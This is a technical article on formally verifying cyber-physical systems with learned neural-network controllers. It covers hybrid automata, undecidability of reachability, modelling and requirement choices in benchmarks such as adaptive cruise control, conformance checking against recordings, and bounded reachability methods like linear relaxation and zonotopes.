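# Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems with Learned Controllers and Building Their Assurance Cases

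## Learned controllers, hybrid systems and assurance cases

A cyber-physical system is a physical process controlled by software, such as a car with automatic braking or an aircraft on autopilot. Engineers have traditionally written the control software by hand, as rules and formulas that a colleague could read and check. A growing number of systems now use a neural network, called a learned controller, for part of the control. Its behaviour comes from training, either on recorded examples or by trial and error with a numerical reward.

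Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every situation its model allows. Even with a proof, whoever decides whether to put the system into use must still be persuaded. An assurance case is the document written for this purpose, a structured argument, backed by proofs, tests and measurements, that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

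### What "safe" means for a car that follows another

A neural network can control a car following another on a motorway. Several times a second, it takes in the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between the two speeds, and outputs an acceleration. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, use such a car as one of twelve test problems in a yearly comparison of verification tools. The requirement is that the car must never hit the one in front.

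A claim that something "never" happens must hold for every possible run of the system, and there are infinitely many. The starting gap and both speeds can be any real numbers within some range, and the driver ahead may brake at any moment. A test drive or a simulation checks only one run. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, concludes that no finite set of good runs can show that a system is safe, although a single bad run is good evidence that it is unsafe. Engineers also search for bad runs, a practice known as falsification. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, count it among the weaker forms of validation because failing to find a bad run does not guarantee that none exists.

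A second difficulty is that the action that causes a collision may come many steps before it. A car may be fifty metres from an obstacle and already too fast for its brakes to prevent a crash. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the example of a speeding car in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* to show why checking each action only against the next moment is not enough. Whether an acceleration is safe depends on every state it can lead to later.

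A safety problem specifies a set of initial states, in which the system may start, and a set of unsafe states, here those in which the cars touch. The system is safe if no run from any initial state reaches an unsafe state.

### The plant, the controller and the loop

Control engineers call the physical part of the system the plant. For a car following another, the plant is the two vehicles and the laws of motion that govern them. The controller is whatever computes the commands. The plant and the controller act on each other, and together they form the closed loop.

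Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write the loop down in two lines. If x is the state of the plant, u the command, N the network and P the plant, then step k of the loop is

u_k = N(x_{k−1})

x_k = P(x_{k−1}, u_k)

The network maps the last state to a command, the plant maps the state and the command to a new state, and the cycle repeats. Real vehicles move continuously, so a more faithful model describes the plant with a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), where ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes under the command u. The network still runs only at fixed intervals. The car holds each command until the next one arrives (a "zero-order hold"), and in that time it can cover several metres without correction.

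### Hybrid automata

The closed loop mixes smooth motion with sudden changes, such as a new command or a switch from cruising to braking. The standard model for this is the hybrid automaton. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) gives the definition that most later work follows and illustrates it with a thermostat. The table shows the definition alongside the thermostat example.

| Part | Formal definition | In the thermostat |
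|---|---|---|
| Modes | a finite set V | Off and On |
| Continuous variables | a finite list X = {x₁, …, xₙ} of real numbers | x, the temperature |
| Initial states | for each mode v, a condition init(v) on X | Off, with x = 20 |
| Flows | for each mode v, a condition flow(v) on X and its rates of change | Off: ẋ = −0.1x; On: ẋ = 5 − 0.1x |
| Mode invariants | for each mode v, a condition inv(v) that must hold while the system stays in v | Off: x ≥ 18; On: x ≤ 22 |
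| Switches | a set E of arrows between modes | Off → On; On → Off |
| Guards | for each switch, a condition on X that permits the jump | Off → On: x < 19; On → Off: x > 21 |
| Resets | for each switch, the values of X after the jump | x stays as it was |

Henzinger combines the guard and the reset into a single "jump condition", but the course notes *Hybrid automata* keep them separate, which is easier to read.

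A run alternates between flowing and jumping. The thermostat starts in Off at 20 degrees and cools along the curve 20e^(−0.1t). After about half a unit of time the temperature drops below 19, and the guard then allows the heater to come on. The heater can stay off until the temperature reaches 18, roughly one time unit after the start, when the mode invariant forces a jump to On. In On the temperature x climbs, and the heater may go off once x passes 21 and must go off by 22. Because switching can happen anywhere between the guard and the mode invariant, one automaton describes infinitely many runs even from a single starting temperature. This freedom lets a model cover a sloppy switch or an unpredictable driver without specifying exactly how either behaves.

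The thermostat is simple enough to verify by inspection. The temperature only falls in mode Off, which stops at 18, and only rises in mode On, which stops at 22. Jumps between modes do not change the temperature. Since the initial temperature is between 18 and 22, the reachable set (all the states that some run visits) contains no temperature outside that range. A set that the system cannot leave once inside is an invariant of the system. This term is easily confused with "mode invariant", which is a condition that the modeller writes into the model and does not have to prove.

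Resets matter more in Henzinger's model of a train on a circular track, which represents the train by its distance from a level crossing. The track is between 2,000 and 5,000 metres long, so when the train is 100 metres past the crossing, the automaton resets the distance to some value between 1,900 and 4,900 metres, which is how far the train must travel to reach the crossing again.

The following car can be modelled in the same way. Its state consists of the positions and speeds, a clock c that runs at rate 1, and the current command u, which stays constant during the flow. When c reaches the control period, a jump resets c to zero and sets u to the network's output. The learned controller is then part of the reset, and the flow describes all the physics. Hybrid programs, which come from logic, describe the same kind of system in program text.

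### The network, alone and in the loop

The networks in question are mostly feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass from input to output through a sequence of layers and never return. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, define one as follows. Start with h₀ = x, the input. Each layer then computes h_k from h_{k−1} in one of two ways:

h_k = W_k h_{k−1} + b_k (an affine map, with a weight matrix W_k and a bias vector b_k)

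h_k = φ_k(h_{k−1}) (an activation function, applied to each entry separately)

Affine layers and activation layers usually alternate, and the output of the last layer is the output of the network. Training sets the weights and biases. A common activation function is the ReLU, max(y, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activation functions, the network would be a single affine map. Activation functions let it bend in many places, and a proof has to deal with each bend as a case.

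Much research proves properties of such a network by itself, for instance that every input in some range gives an output in some other range. This is not enough for a controller, as ACAS Xu shows. ACAS Xu steers unmanned aircraft away from other traffic. Its designers computed a huge table of turn advisories and later compressed an early version by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small networks. One much-studied property of these networks is that they command a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and closing. This property describes one execution of one network. It doesn't cover how the aircraft responds or what the network will output a second later.

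Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the whole control loop. They worked backwards from near-collisions, looking for paths from legitimate starting states. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder flying in a straight line, all of which make the system's task easier. The search usually found a failure in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks commanded a turn back into it. Random simulation would probably have missed many of these failures. For encounters in which the aircraft start at different heights, batches of 1.5 million simulated flights averaged 0.07 near-collisions, so most batches contained none.

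### Why no algorithm settles every case

The reachability problem is to decide, for any hybrid automaton and any unsafe set, whether a run can get from the initial states to the unsafe ones. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly and in finite time for every input. They showed that this is true even when the only continuous variables are clocks running at rate 1 and one stopwatch, a clock that the automaton can pause.

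Their proof relies on an old result about two-counter machines, which are simple computers with two whole-number counters and instructions to add one, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it eventually stops. The proof uses an automaton that imitates the machine and reaches a certain mode exactly when the machine stops. A general method for deciding reachability would therefore also decide whether any two-counter machine stops, so no such method exists.

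Schilling and Zimmermann extend the same argument to learned controllers. The state is three numbers: the current line of the program and the two counters. A handful of ReLU neurons can output 1 when the line number equals a given value and 0 for every other whole number, so they can pick out the instruction that applies. A network with six hidden layers can therefore compute one step of the machine. The plant only feeds the network's output back as the next input. The loop then runs the program, so deciding whether it ever reaches the final line means deciding whether the program stops. A neural controller therefore makes the problem undecidable even when the physics is trivial. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that with nonlinear physics the problem is undecidable whatever the controller.

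Undecidability means that no single algorithm works for all systems, but a proof for a particular car may still exist. Algorithms also exist for some restricted classes of system. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) give one for automata in which each variable changes at a rate within fixed bounds, independently of the other variables, and is reset whenever those bounds change. Cars fall outside this class because the gap shrinks at a rate that depends on both cars' speeds, and speed is not reset when the brake comes on. Outside such classes, one can still compute the states reachable in one step, then in two, and so on, but the computation may never end, because it may keep finding new states without reaching an unsafe one.

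### Over-approximation, and the answer "unknown"

Verification tools avoid this obstacle by computing an over-approximation of the reachable set, which is easier to compute than the exact set. An over-approximation contains every reachable state and may contain others. If it contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it contains some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach any of them.

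This can happen even with a single neuron. Suppose its input x ranges from −1 to 1 and its output is max(x, 0), so the true outputs run from 0 to 1. Tools often replace the bent function with a straight line plus an error band, because straight lines are easy to push through the next layer. Koller and colleagues use this kind of enclosure, which for this input range is 0.5x plus an error between 0 and 0.5. The band contains every true output, but at x = −1 it reaches down to −0.5, so the computed outputs run from −0.5 to 1. If anything below −0.1 counts as unsafe, the check fails even though the neuron is safe. If the tool splits the input range at zero, the function is straight on each half, so the error disappears and the proof succeeds. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially in a large network.

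A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it reaches a definite answer for every system in finite time. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound method's counterexamples to be genuine. For a ReLU network by itself, a method can in theory be both sound and complete, though the worst cases take very long. For general hybrid automata, undecidability rules out having both, so developers of safety tools give up completeness, and a sound tool needs a third answer besides "safe" and "unsafe".

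Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound. A tool's value lies in how often it can give a definite answer without ever being wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this yearly competition awards 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong one, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones.

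An "unknown" result depends on both the tool and the problem. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares several tools on closed-loop problems. The tool CORA is inconclusive on two problems, a model of an airplane and one of attitude control, that two other tools solve.

### From a proof to an assurance case

If the tool returns "safe", it has proved that the controller is safe under the dynamics of the model, as Kresse and colleagues state of their own check. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that accurate models are often unavailable in practice, and that those which exist tend to be either simplified or too complex to use. A model may not account for worn tyres, wet roads or a sensor that reports the gap late.

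The software can also differ from its model. Many verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic, while the network in the car computes with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for inputs so close to a boundary that rounding changes the verdict. Bak and Tran faced a larger mismatch. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the safety of a version of ACAS Xu that rounds the state to a coarse grid before passing it to the networks. They state that such a proof does not carry over to the original system.

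Failures found in an idealized model are more likely to carry over to the real system than proofs of safety are. A system that collides in a model with perfect sensors and a predictable opponent is unlikely to do better in real flight, but avoiding collisions in that model shows only that the system is safe under the easiest conditions.

An assurance case should address this gap openly. It consists of a claim about the system, an argument for the claim, the evidence supporting the argument, and the assumptions under which the claim holds. ISO/IEC (2011) standardised this structure, and the current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), keeps claims and evidence and adds explicit types for context and for steps of inference. For the following car, the top claim might be that it does not run into the vehicle ahead on dry motorways. The argument would break this into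 the smaller claims that the model is safe, that the model describes the real car closely enough, and that the network in the car is the one in the proof. Verification supports the first claim, while the second needs track measurements and the third needs checks on the software. The case must also state how hard the car ahead is assumed to brake. According to its scope statement, the 2011 edition of the standard required an assurance case to contain these parts but set no requirements on the quality of their contents.

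### The order of the work

Engineers first define the model and the safety requirement, since every later result refers to them. They then compute which states the control loop can reach over the next few seconds. If the result is "unsafe" or "unknown", they refine the analysis or repair the controller. Because this analysis covers only a few seconds, they next prove safety without a time limit, either in a logic for hybrid systems or by finding an invariant set that excludes the unsafe states. On the road, monitors check that the car still behaves as modelled and override the network when it outputs a dangerous action. For controllers that work from camera images or are too large to analyse, safety may have to rest mostly on these monitors. Someone must also check the verification tools, which have bugs like other software. Only then is there enough evidence to build the assurance case and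 submit it to a regulator.

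## Writing the model and the safety requirement

A verification tool only checks whether the engineers' model meets their safety requirement. If the model omits something that happens on the road, or the requirement omits a way of causing harm, the tool can return a correct proof that doesn't show the real system is safe. Most of these omissions come from choices that look like technical details.

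### The adaptive cruise control benchmark

Sasaki and colleagues define the car-following problem of the 2026 ARCH competition in enough detail to work through by hand. It has two cars: the "ego" car, which the network controls, and the "lead" car in front. Each has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, and both obey the same equations:

ẋ = v

v̇ = a

ȧ = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001v²

Here a_c is the commanded acceleration. Under the third equation, a car responds to a command gradually. Its acceleration completes about 63% of the change in the first half second and nearly all of it within two seconds. The last term is air drag.

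Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 neurons computes a_c for the ego car. Besides the gap and the speeds, it receives a set speed (30 m/s) and a desired time gap (1.4 s). The lead car's command is −2 m/s² from the first moment, as if its driver had suddenly braked. The initial sets are narrow:

| | Lead car | Ego car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 m | 10 to 11 m |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 m/s | 30 to 30.2 m/s |
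| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

Writing D for the distance x_lead − x_ego, the requirement is that for 5 seconds

D ≥ 10 + 1.4 v_ego

This requirement is stricter than avoiding a collision, since the ego car must have 52 m of clear road ahead at 30 m/s. But it covers only five seconds, so it doesn't rule out a violation later.

The lead car starts between 90 and 110 m and the ego car between 10 and 11 m, so the initial distance between them ranges from 79 to 100 m. The required distance is 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 m at the lower starting speed and 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 m at the higher. In the worst case, the ego car therefore starts with 79 − 52.28 = 26.72 m to spare. If this margin were negative, some runs would be unsafe before the controller acted, and no network could meet the requirement.

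### How long, and how hard the lead car brakes

Is 26.72 m a little or a lot? One way to find out is to imagine an ego car that ignores the lead car and simply holds its speed. The lead car's acceleration settles near −2.05 m/s², the command plus a little drag. After t seconds it has fallen behind the position it would have reached at constant speed by about

2.05 (t²/2 − t/2 + 1/4)

which is 21 m at t = 5. But the lead car also starts at least 1.8 m/s faster than the ego car, which adds 9 m over the same time. From the worst starting state, the distance after five seconds is about 79 + 9 − 21 = 67 m, still well above 52.28 m.

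So a car that does not respond to the traffic ahead meets the requirement. It would violate the requirement after about 6.6 seconds and hit the lead car a little after ten. All four tools in the competition verified this benchmark. Their proofs exclude some bad networks, such as one that accelerates hard towards the braking car, but they are not evidence that the network brakes when it needs to, because the horizon ends before braking becomes necessary.

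A longer horizon would fix this, but over-approximations tend to grow with every control step, so a tool that can prove the requirement for five seconds may return "unknown" for ten. Harder braking would also fix it. A command of −2 is a moderate slowdown, and an emergency stop on a dry road is closer to −8. With −8, the car that holds its speed breaks the requirement after about 3.3 seconds, so a five-second horizon is long enough to test the network.

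### Which disturbances to admit

A disturbance is any influence on the plant that the controller does not choose, such as wind, a slope or another driver. The modeller specifies a set of disturbances, and the proof covers only the disturbances in that set. The cruise control benchmark includes no disturbances after the run begins. The lead car follows one fixed command, so the proof does not cover a lead driver who brakes, releases the brake and brakes again.

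Another of the competition's problems, a simple car model called the unicycle, includes an error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration. The tool JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof covers only errors that stay the same for the whole ten-second run. The proof does not cover an error that varies within the same bounds, even though the two models look almost identical on paper.

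Sometimes the choice of set determines whether a system is verified. VerticalCAS, a relative of the ACAS Xu system, advises a pilot once a second to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. The aircraft must keep their distance for every possible choice. Some tools cannot handle all the choices at once, so the organisers allowed them to fix one rule for the pilot: always take the middle acceleration, or always take the worst one, meaning the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, two tools verified the system with the middle acceleration and found a violation with the worst one. The first result covers only a pilot who always takes the middle acceleration. Even the "worst" rule does not cover every pilot, because the most dangerous choice at one step need not belong to the most dangerous sequence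 of ten choices.

### Sampled or continuous control

Real controllers hold each command until the next one ("sample-and-hold"), but some tools model the network as reacting continuously. This often makes the mathematics easier, and it might seem harmless, or even slightly optimistic about the real controller.

A controller can also meet its requirement under sample-and-hold but violate it under continuous feedback, as the competition's single pendulum shows. A motor at the pivot has to bring an inverted pendulum towards upright. The pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from vertical, and the network updates the torque every 0.05 seconds. From 0.5 to 1 second after the start, the angle must lie between 0 and 1. Three tools modelled the controller with sample-and-hold and verified it. The fourth, immrax, supports only continuous feedback. It falsified the same network with a simulation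 from the upper corner of the initial set, in which the angle had not fallen below 1 after half a second.

Both verdicts can be right, since they concern different systems. They probably differ because a held command is slightly out of date. It was computed when the pendulum was further from upright, so it pushes a little harder than the network's current output would, and the deadline is tight enough for that small difference to change the verdict. Neither model can safely replace the other, so an engineer has to model the timing that the real computer will have, including any delay between reading and acting.

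### Writing the requirement

Most requirements for learned controllers combine a few simple forms. An avoid requirement, the kind used so far, specifies a set of unsafe states that the system must not enter. A reach requirement specifies a set that the system must enter by some deadline, and a remain requirement specifies a set that it must not leave. Samari and colleagues give reach-while-avoid as a common combination, in which a vehicle should reach a target region without touching the obstacles on the way. The combination matters because a robot could satisfy an avoid requirement alone by never moving.

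Temporal logic is a notation for building longer requirements out of such pieces. It adds operators such as "always" (written G) and "eventually" (F) to ordinary logic. In signal temporal logic, a version for continuous quantities, each operator carries a time interval. The cruise control requirement becomes

G_[0,5] (D ≥ 10 + 1.4 v_ego)

and the pendulum's becomes G_[0.5,1] (0 ≤ θ ≤ 1), where θ is the angle. A formula of this kind also has a numerical value, its robustness, which measures how far a run is from violating it. For the cruise control formula this is the smallest value of D − (10 + 1.4 v_ego) during the five seconds. The car that holds its speed scores about 14.7 m from the worst starting state.

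Translating a rule written for people means supplying numbers that it lacks. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) does this for the international rules on avoiding collisions at sea, using model ships in a laboratory pool. Its formula for a head-on encounter requires three conditions to hold throughout an interval from 1 to 2.5 seconds ahead: the other ship lies within 10 degrees of the bow, it points roughly back at one's own ship, and there is a risk of collision. Defining "risk" also requires a number, the time horizon for the possible collision. Someone has to choose this horizon, and no proof can show that the choice is right. Doubling it in simulation made the ship begin its evasive turn after 4.0 seconds on average instead of 6.8.

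An incomplete requirement is more dangerous than a vague one, because a tool can prove it. If an ego car brakes to a standstill in the fast lane of a motorway, the distance to the car ahead only grows, so the cruise control requirement holds indefinitely while the traffic behind crashes into the stationary car. The requirement cannot express this danger because the model has no car behind the ego car. Adding one means revising the equations, the initial sets and the disturbances. The benchmark's requirement can also be too strong. If another driver cuts in 30 m ahead at motorway speed, the ego car violates the requirement before it can react, so a usable version has to state what the car must do in that situation and how quickly it must restore the gap. A requirement can also be inconsistent with the simulator, as in a highway-driving study discussed later under differential dynamic logic.

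### Checking the model against recordings

None of this establishes whether the real car behaves like the model. The difficulty is in modeling the plant, since the network's weights are known exactly. Errors in camera output are a separate and harder problem, which belongs with the discussion of camera-based controllers.

Engineers test the plant model by conformance checking. They record the real vehicle from a known starting state with known commands, compute the model's reachable set for the same start and commands, and check whether each measurement lies inside the reachable set for the time it was taken. If any measurement lies outside, they enlarge the disturbance set until all of them lie inside. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) turns this last step into the optimisation problem of finding the disturbance bounds that give the smallest reachable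 sets while still containing every measurement. The sets should be small because a model that allows almost any behaviour would contain every recording but could not be used to prove anything about the vehicle.

The property that engineers want is called reachset conformance. If Y_k is the set of outputs that can occur at time step k, then

Y_k(real system) ⊆ Y_k(model)

for every time step and every test that anyone could run. Avoid requirements then carry over from the model to the car, because an output that the model cannot reach is one that the car cannot reach either.

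Requirements that relate outputs at different times need a closer match between model and system than reachset conformance. Suppose a real car's gap is either wide at two successive moments or narrow at both, while the model's gap always switches from wide to narrow or from narrow to wide. Both systems can show either gap at each moment, so the model is reachset-conformant. Yet the statement "a narrow gap is wide again at the next step" is true of the model and false of the car. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) distinguishes two stricter relations. Trace conformance means that the model can reproduce every complete sequence of the real system's outputs, so temporal-logic requirements on those outputs that hold for the model also hold for the system. Simulation conformance means that the model also reproduces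 the internal states behind the outputs, so requirements on the states carry over too, but this requires measuring those states first.

All three relations cover infinitely many possible tests, and a recording campaign is finite. Lützow and Althoff note that engineers can therefore check conformance for the samples they have but cannot prove it in general. In their study of EDGAR, an automated research car, they fitted the disturbance bounds to 84 short recordings of position, steering and speed, and then tested the model on 304 others. The model contained 98.9% of the new measurements. Scaling the disturbance set by a factor of 1.2 raised this to 99.2%, and only a factor of 3 captured all of them.

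Lützow and Althoff attribute the large factor to outliers and suggest that removing them would help. That would improve the fit, but for a safety argument engineers need to explain an outlier before deleting it, since a faulty sensor and a skidding car can both produce one. If engineers adopt the factor of 3 because it covers the 304 test recordings, those recordings have become part of the fitting, and the factor has to be tested on new ones.

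The ship experiments had the same problem. Dietrich and colleagues took their disturbance bounds from the extremes of about 100 trials, and the disturbance exceeded those bounds in 2 of 60 later trials with waves. They point out that exceeding the bounds does not necessarily push the ship outside its computed reachable set, but a proof that assumes the bounds does not apply to those two trials.

Statistics can put a number on what remains. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, show that if engineers fit p parameters to n recordings, the model will contain a complete new recording with an expected probability of at least

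1 − p/(n + 1)

provided that the new recording comes from the same kind of situation as the old ones. They applied their method to a car brake on a test bench. The brake's hydraulic unit has a dead time of 0.14 seconds before pressure begins to change, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 4.2 m. The cruise control benchmark has no such dead time, only a gradual response.

The team recorded eight stops under different conditions, with the brake hot or cold, wet, dry or corroded. A model fitted to six of them also contained the other two, which is encouraging. But even if the six disturbance bounds are the only fitted parameters, six recordings guarantee only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Reaching 99% would take 599 recordings. Lützow and colleagues say that eight cases are enough to demonstrate the method but far too few for a useful guarantee.

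They then doubled one gain in the software that controls the brake pressure and recorded another stop. Pressure now built up faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the measurements left the old model's reachable set. Refitting widened one disturbance bound from 1.30 to 1.71 and another from 0.27 to 0.73. Any safety proof that relied on the old bounds would have to be rerun with the new ones, and might fail with the larger disturbances.

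## Computing the states a closed loop can reach in bounded time

Once the model and the requirement exist, the next step is to compute every state the closed loop can reach before a deadline. Most of the effort in this field goes into keeping the over-approximation of these states small enough to exclude unsafe states that the real system never reaches.

### The propagation loop

Tools for neural controllers mostly repeat the same few steps once per control period. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe a loop of this kind:

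1. Take a set X that contains every state the plant can be in when the controller next runs.
2. Bound the network's outputs on X. This gives a set U that contains every command the network could issue.
3. Hold the command for one period. The tool adds u to the state variables with the equation u̇ = 0, so u can be any member of U but cannot change before the next sample.
4. Enclose all solutions of the plant's differential equations over the period, usually in several shorter steps.
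5. Check the enclosure against the unsafe states. Then use the part that belongs to the end of the period as the new X and go back to step 2.

For the cruise control benchmark, this makes 50 rounds.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a short proof by induction that the loop is sound. The first X contains all the initial states. If X contains every state reachable at one sample, the next X contains every state reachable at the next sample, because each step in between can add states but never removes any. Crude bounds therefore reduce precision without affecting soundness.

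The check in step 5 has to cover the whole period between samples, because a car at 30 m/s moves three metres in that time and a proof about the samples alone would not exclude a collision. Xie and Alanwar's proofs cover a time-discretised model at the sampling instants. Extending them to continuous motion requires two more error terms, which they describe but leave out of their experiments.

### A controller with two neurons

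The effect of different bounds is easiest to see in a system small enough to work through by hand. The plant is x⁺ = x + 0.5u, where x⁺ is the next state, and the controller is

u = −(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

One neuron responds to positive x and the other to negative x, and together they output −x. The closed loop is therefore x⁺ = 0.5x, which halves the state at every step. If x starts anywhere in [−1, 1], the exact reachable set after one step is [−0.5, 0.5]. A general tool has to derive this from the weights and the two ReLUs.

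Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so u lies in [−1, 1], and x⁺ lies in [−1, 1] + 0.5 × [−1, 1] = [−1.5, 1.5]. The computed interval is wider than the starting one, although every actual run moves towards zero.

The error comes from the addition, which combines x = 1 with u = 1, although the network issues that command only at x = −1. In a car-following system, the same error would combine a small gap to the lead car with the acceleration that the network commands when the gap is wide. Tighter output bounds cannot remove the error, because [−1, 1] is already the exact range of the network's output. The tool has to preserve the relation between state and command when it computes the next state.

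Linear relaxation does this by bounding u with functions of x. When the input z of a ReLU can be anything from ℓ < 0 to r > 0, the output lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ r(z − ℓ)/(r − ℓ)

The lower slope α can be any number from 0 to 1, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain. In the example ℓ = −1 and r = 1. With α = 0.5, the two neurons satisfy

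0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

−0.5x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

so u lies between −x − 0.5 and −x + 0.5. Substituting this into the plant gives

0.5x − 0.25 ≤ x⁺ ≤ 0.5x + 0.25

and for x in [−1, 1] the next state lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. That is half the width of the interval result, and the set now shrinks, as it should.

The choice of α matters a good deal, and the best choice for the network is not the best for the loop:

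| Lower slope α | Bounds on u alone | Bounds on x⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 0.5 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.75, 0.75] |
| 1 | [−2, 2] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

A relaxation slope of 0 gives an exact bound on the network's output but the loosest bound on the next state, and a slope of 1 does the reverse. A tool that tunes its relaxation only on the network can therefore pick the worst slope for the closed loop. Li and colleagues instead bound the plant and controller as a single function from the state x to the next state x⁺, so the slopes can be chosen to tighten the bound on the next state.

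Splitting the initial set at zero also gives the exact answer. On [0, 1] the first ReLU passes its input through and the second outputs 0, so u = −x without any error and x⁺ lies in [0, 0.5]. The other half gives [−0.5, 0], and the union is [−0.5, 0.5]. The same split helps interval arithmetic less. On [0, 1] intervals give u in [−1, 0] and x⁺ in [−0.5, 1], so the union of the two halves is still [−1, 1]. Splitting removes the error caused by the bend in the ReLU, but interval addition still doesn't account for the dependence of u on x.

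For the second step, each method starts from the set it computed in the first. All the bounds in this system scale with the width of the set, so each method multiplies the width by a fixed factor at every step.

| Method | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, or split at zero | ±0.5 | ±0.25 | ±0.001 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0.5 | ±0.75 | ±0.5625 | ±0.056 |
| Intervals | ±1.5 | ±2.25 | ±57.7 |

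Whether an error of this size matters depends on the requirement. The relaxation proves that the state never leaves [−1, 1], which intervals cannot prove for even one step. If the requirement were that x lies within ±0.1 after five steps, the true bound of ±0.031 would satisfy it, but the relaxation would give ±0.237, so the verdict would be "unknown".

### Bounding larger networks

In a deep network, the order in which a tool combines the relaxations affects how tight the bounds are. CROWN, the algorithm behind Li and colleagues' verifier, works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons and replaces each neuron with one of its two lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. It then multiplies by the weight matrix of the previous layer and repeats the process until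 only the inputs are left. Terms in the same variable add up or cancel along the way, before the bound is evaluated numerically. Interval arithmetic works forwards and immediately reduces each neuron to a separate range, so these terms cannot cancel.

CROWN needs the range of a neuron's input to draw the lines for that neuron, and it can get this range by running the same procedure on the earlier layers. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, so it is practical to cut the input set into pieces and bound each one. Li and colleagues report handling tens of thousands of pieces at the same time on a graphics processor. But the number of pieces grows quickly. The plant in the cruise control benchmark has six state variables, and halving the range of each gives 64 pieces. Their tool therefore gives priority to splitting the variable with the largest product of the current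 bound's slope and the range's width.

Another way to keep the link is to choose a kind of set that contains it. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + b_m g_m

where c is a centre, the g's are fixed vectors and each factor b is a number between −1 and 1. Two quantities that contain the same factor rise and fall together. In the example, x = b₁, and each ReLU adds one factor for its own error, which leads to x⁺ = 0.5b₁ − 0.125b₂ + 0.125b₃. The range is again [−0.75, 0.75]. What remains of the error comes from treating b₂ and b₃ as independent. They are in fact always equal, because both neurons deviate from their straight lines by the same amount, and they would cancel.

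Polynomial zonotopes recover part of this cancellation by allowing powers and products of the factors. In Xie and Alanwar's definition, a point of the set has the form

c + Σᵢ (∏ₗ aₗ^{Eₗᵢ}) gᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ

where the exponents Eₗᵢ are whole numbers, the factors a carry the dependencies and the factors b carry the leftover errors. For the example, one can approximate each ReLU by a parabola:

ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x² + 1/16, to within 1/16

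ReLU(−x) = −0.5x + 0.5x² + 1/16, to within 1/16

The two x² terms contain the same factor and cancel when the controller subtracts one neuron from the other. This leaves u = −x to within 1/8, and x⁺ lies in about [−0.56, 0.56] without any splitting.

The usual polynomial approximation of a smooth activation function is a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function and its derivatives at one point and is very accurate nearby. For the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs between −π and π, because the function has a pole at iπ in the complex plane. If a neuron's input runs from −4 to 4, raising the degree makes the fit worse at the ends. Sharper sigmoids, which controllers use to blend between modes, have poles even closer to zero. Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev polynomial, which they fit to the whole interval. For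 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1] at degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times as wide as the true range, and the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. Changing only the polynomial moved some of their closed-loop requirements from "unknown" to "proven". The two methods give identical results when the dynamics are already polynomial.

A tool can also analyze a ReLU network exactly by following both sides of the bend at zero in each neuron's activation function. *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang, 2023) does this with star sets, which are convex sets that take little computation to split in two. A network with N neurons can produce 2^N star sets, or about 10³⁰ for the 100-neuron cruise control network. Only neurons whose input range includes zero cause a split, so exact analysis can still be practical when the input set is narrow.

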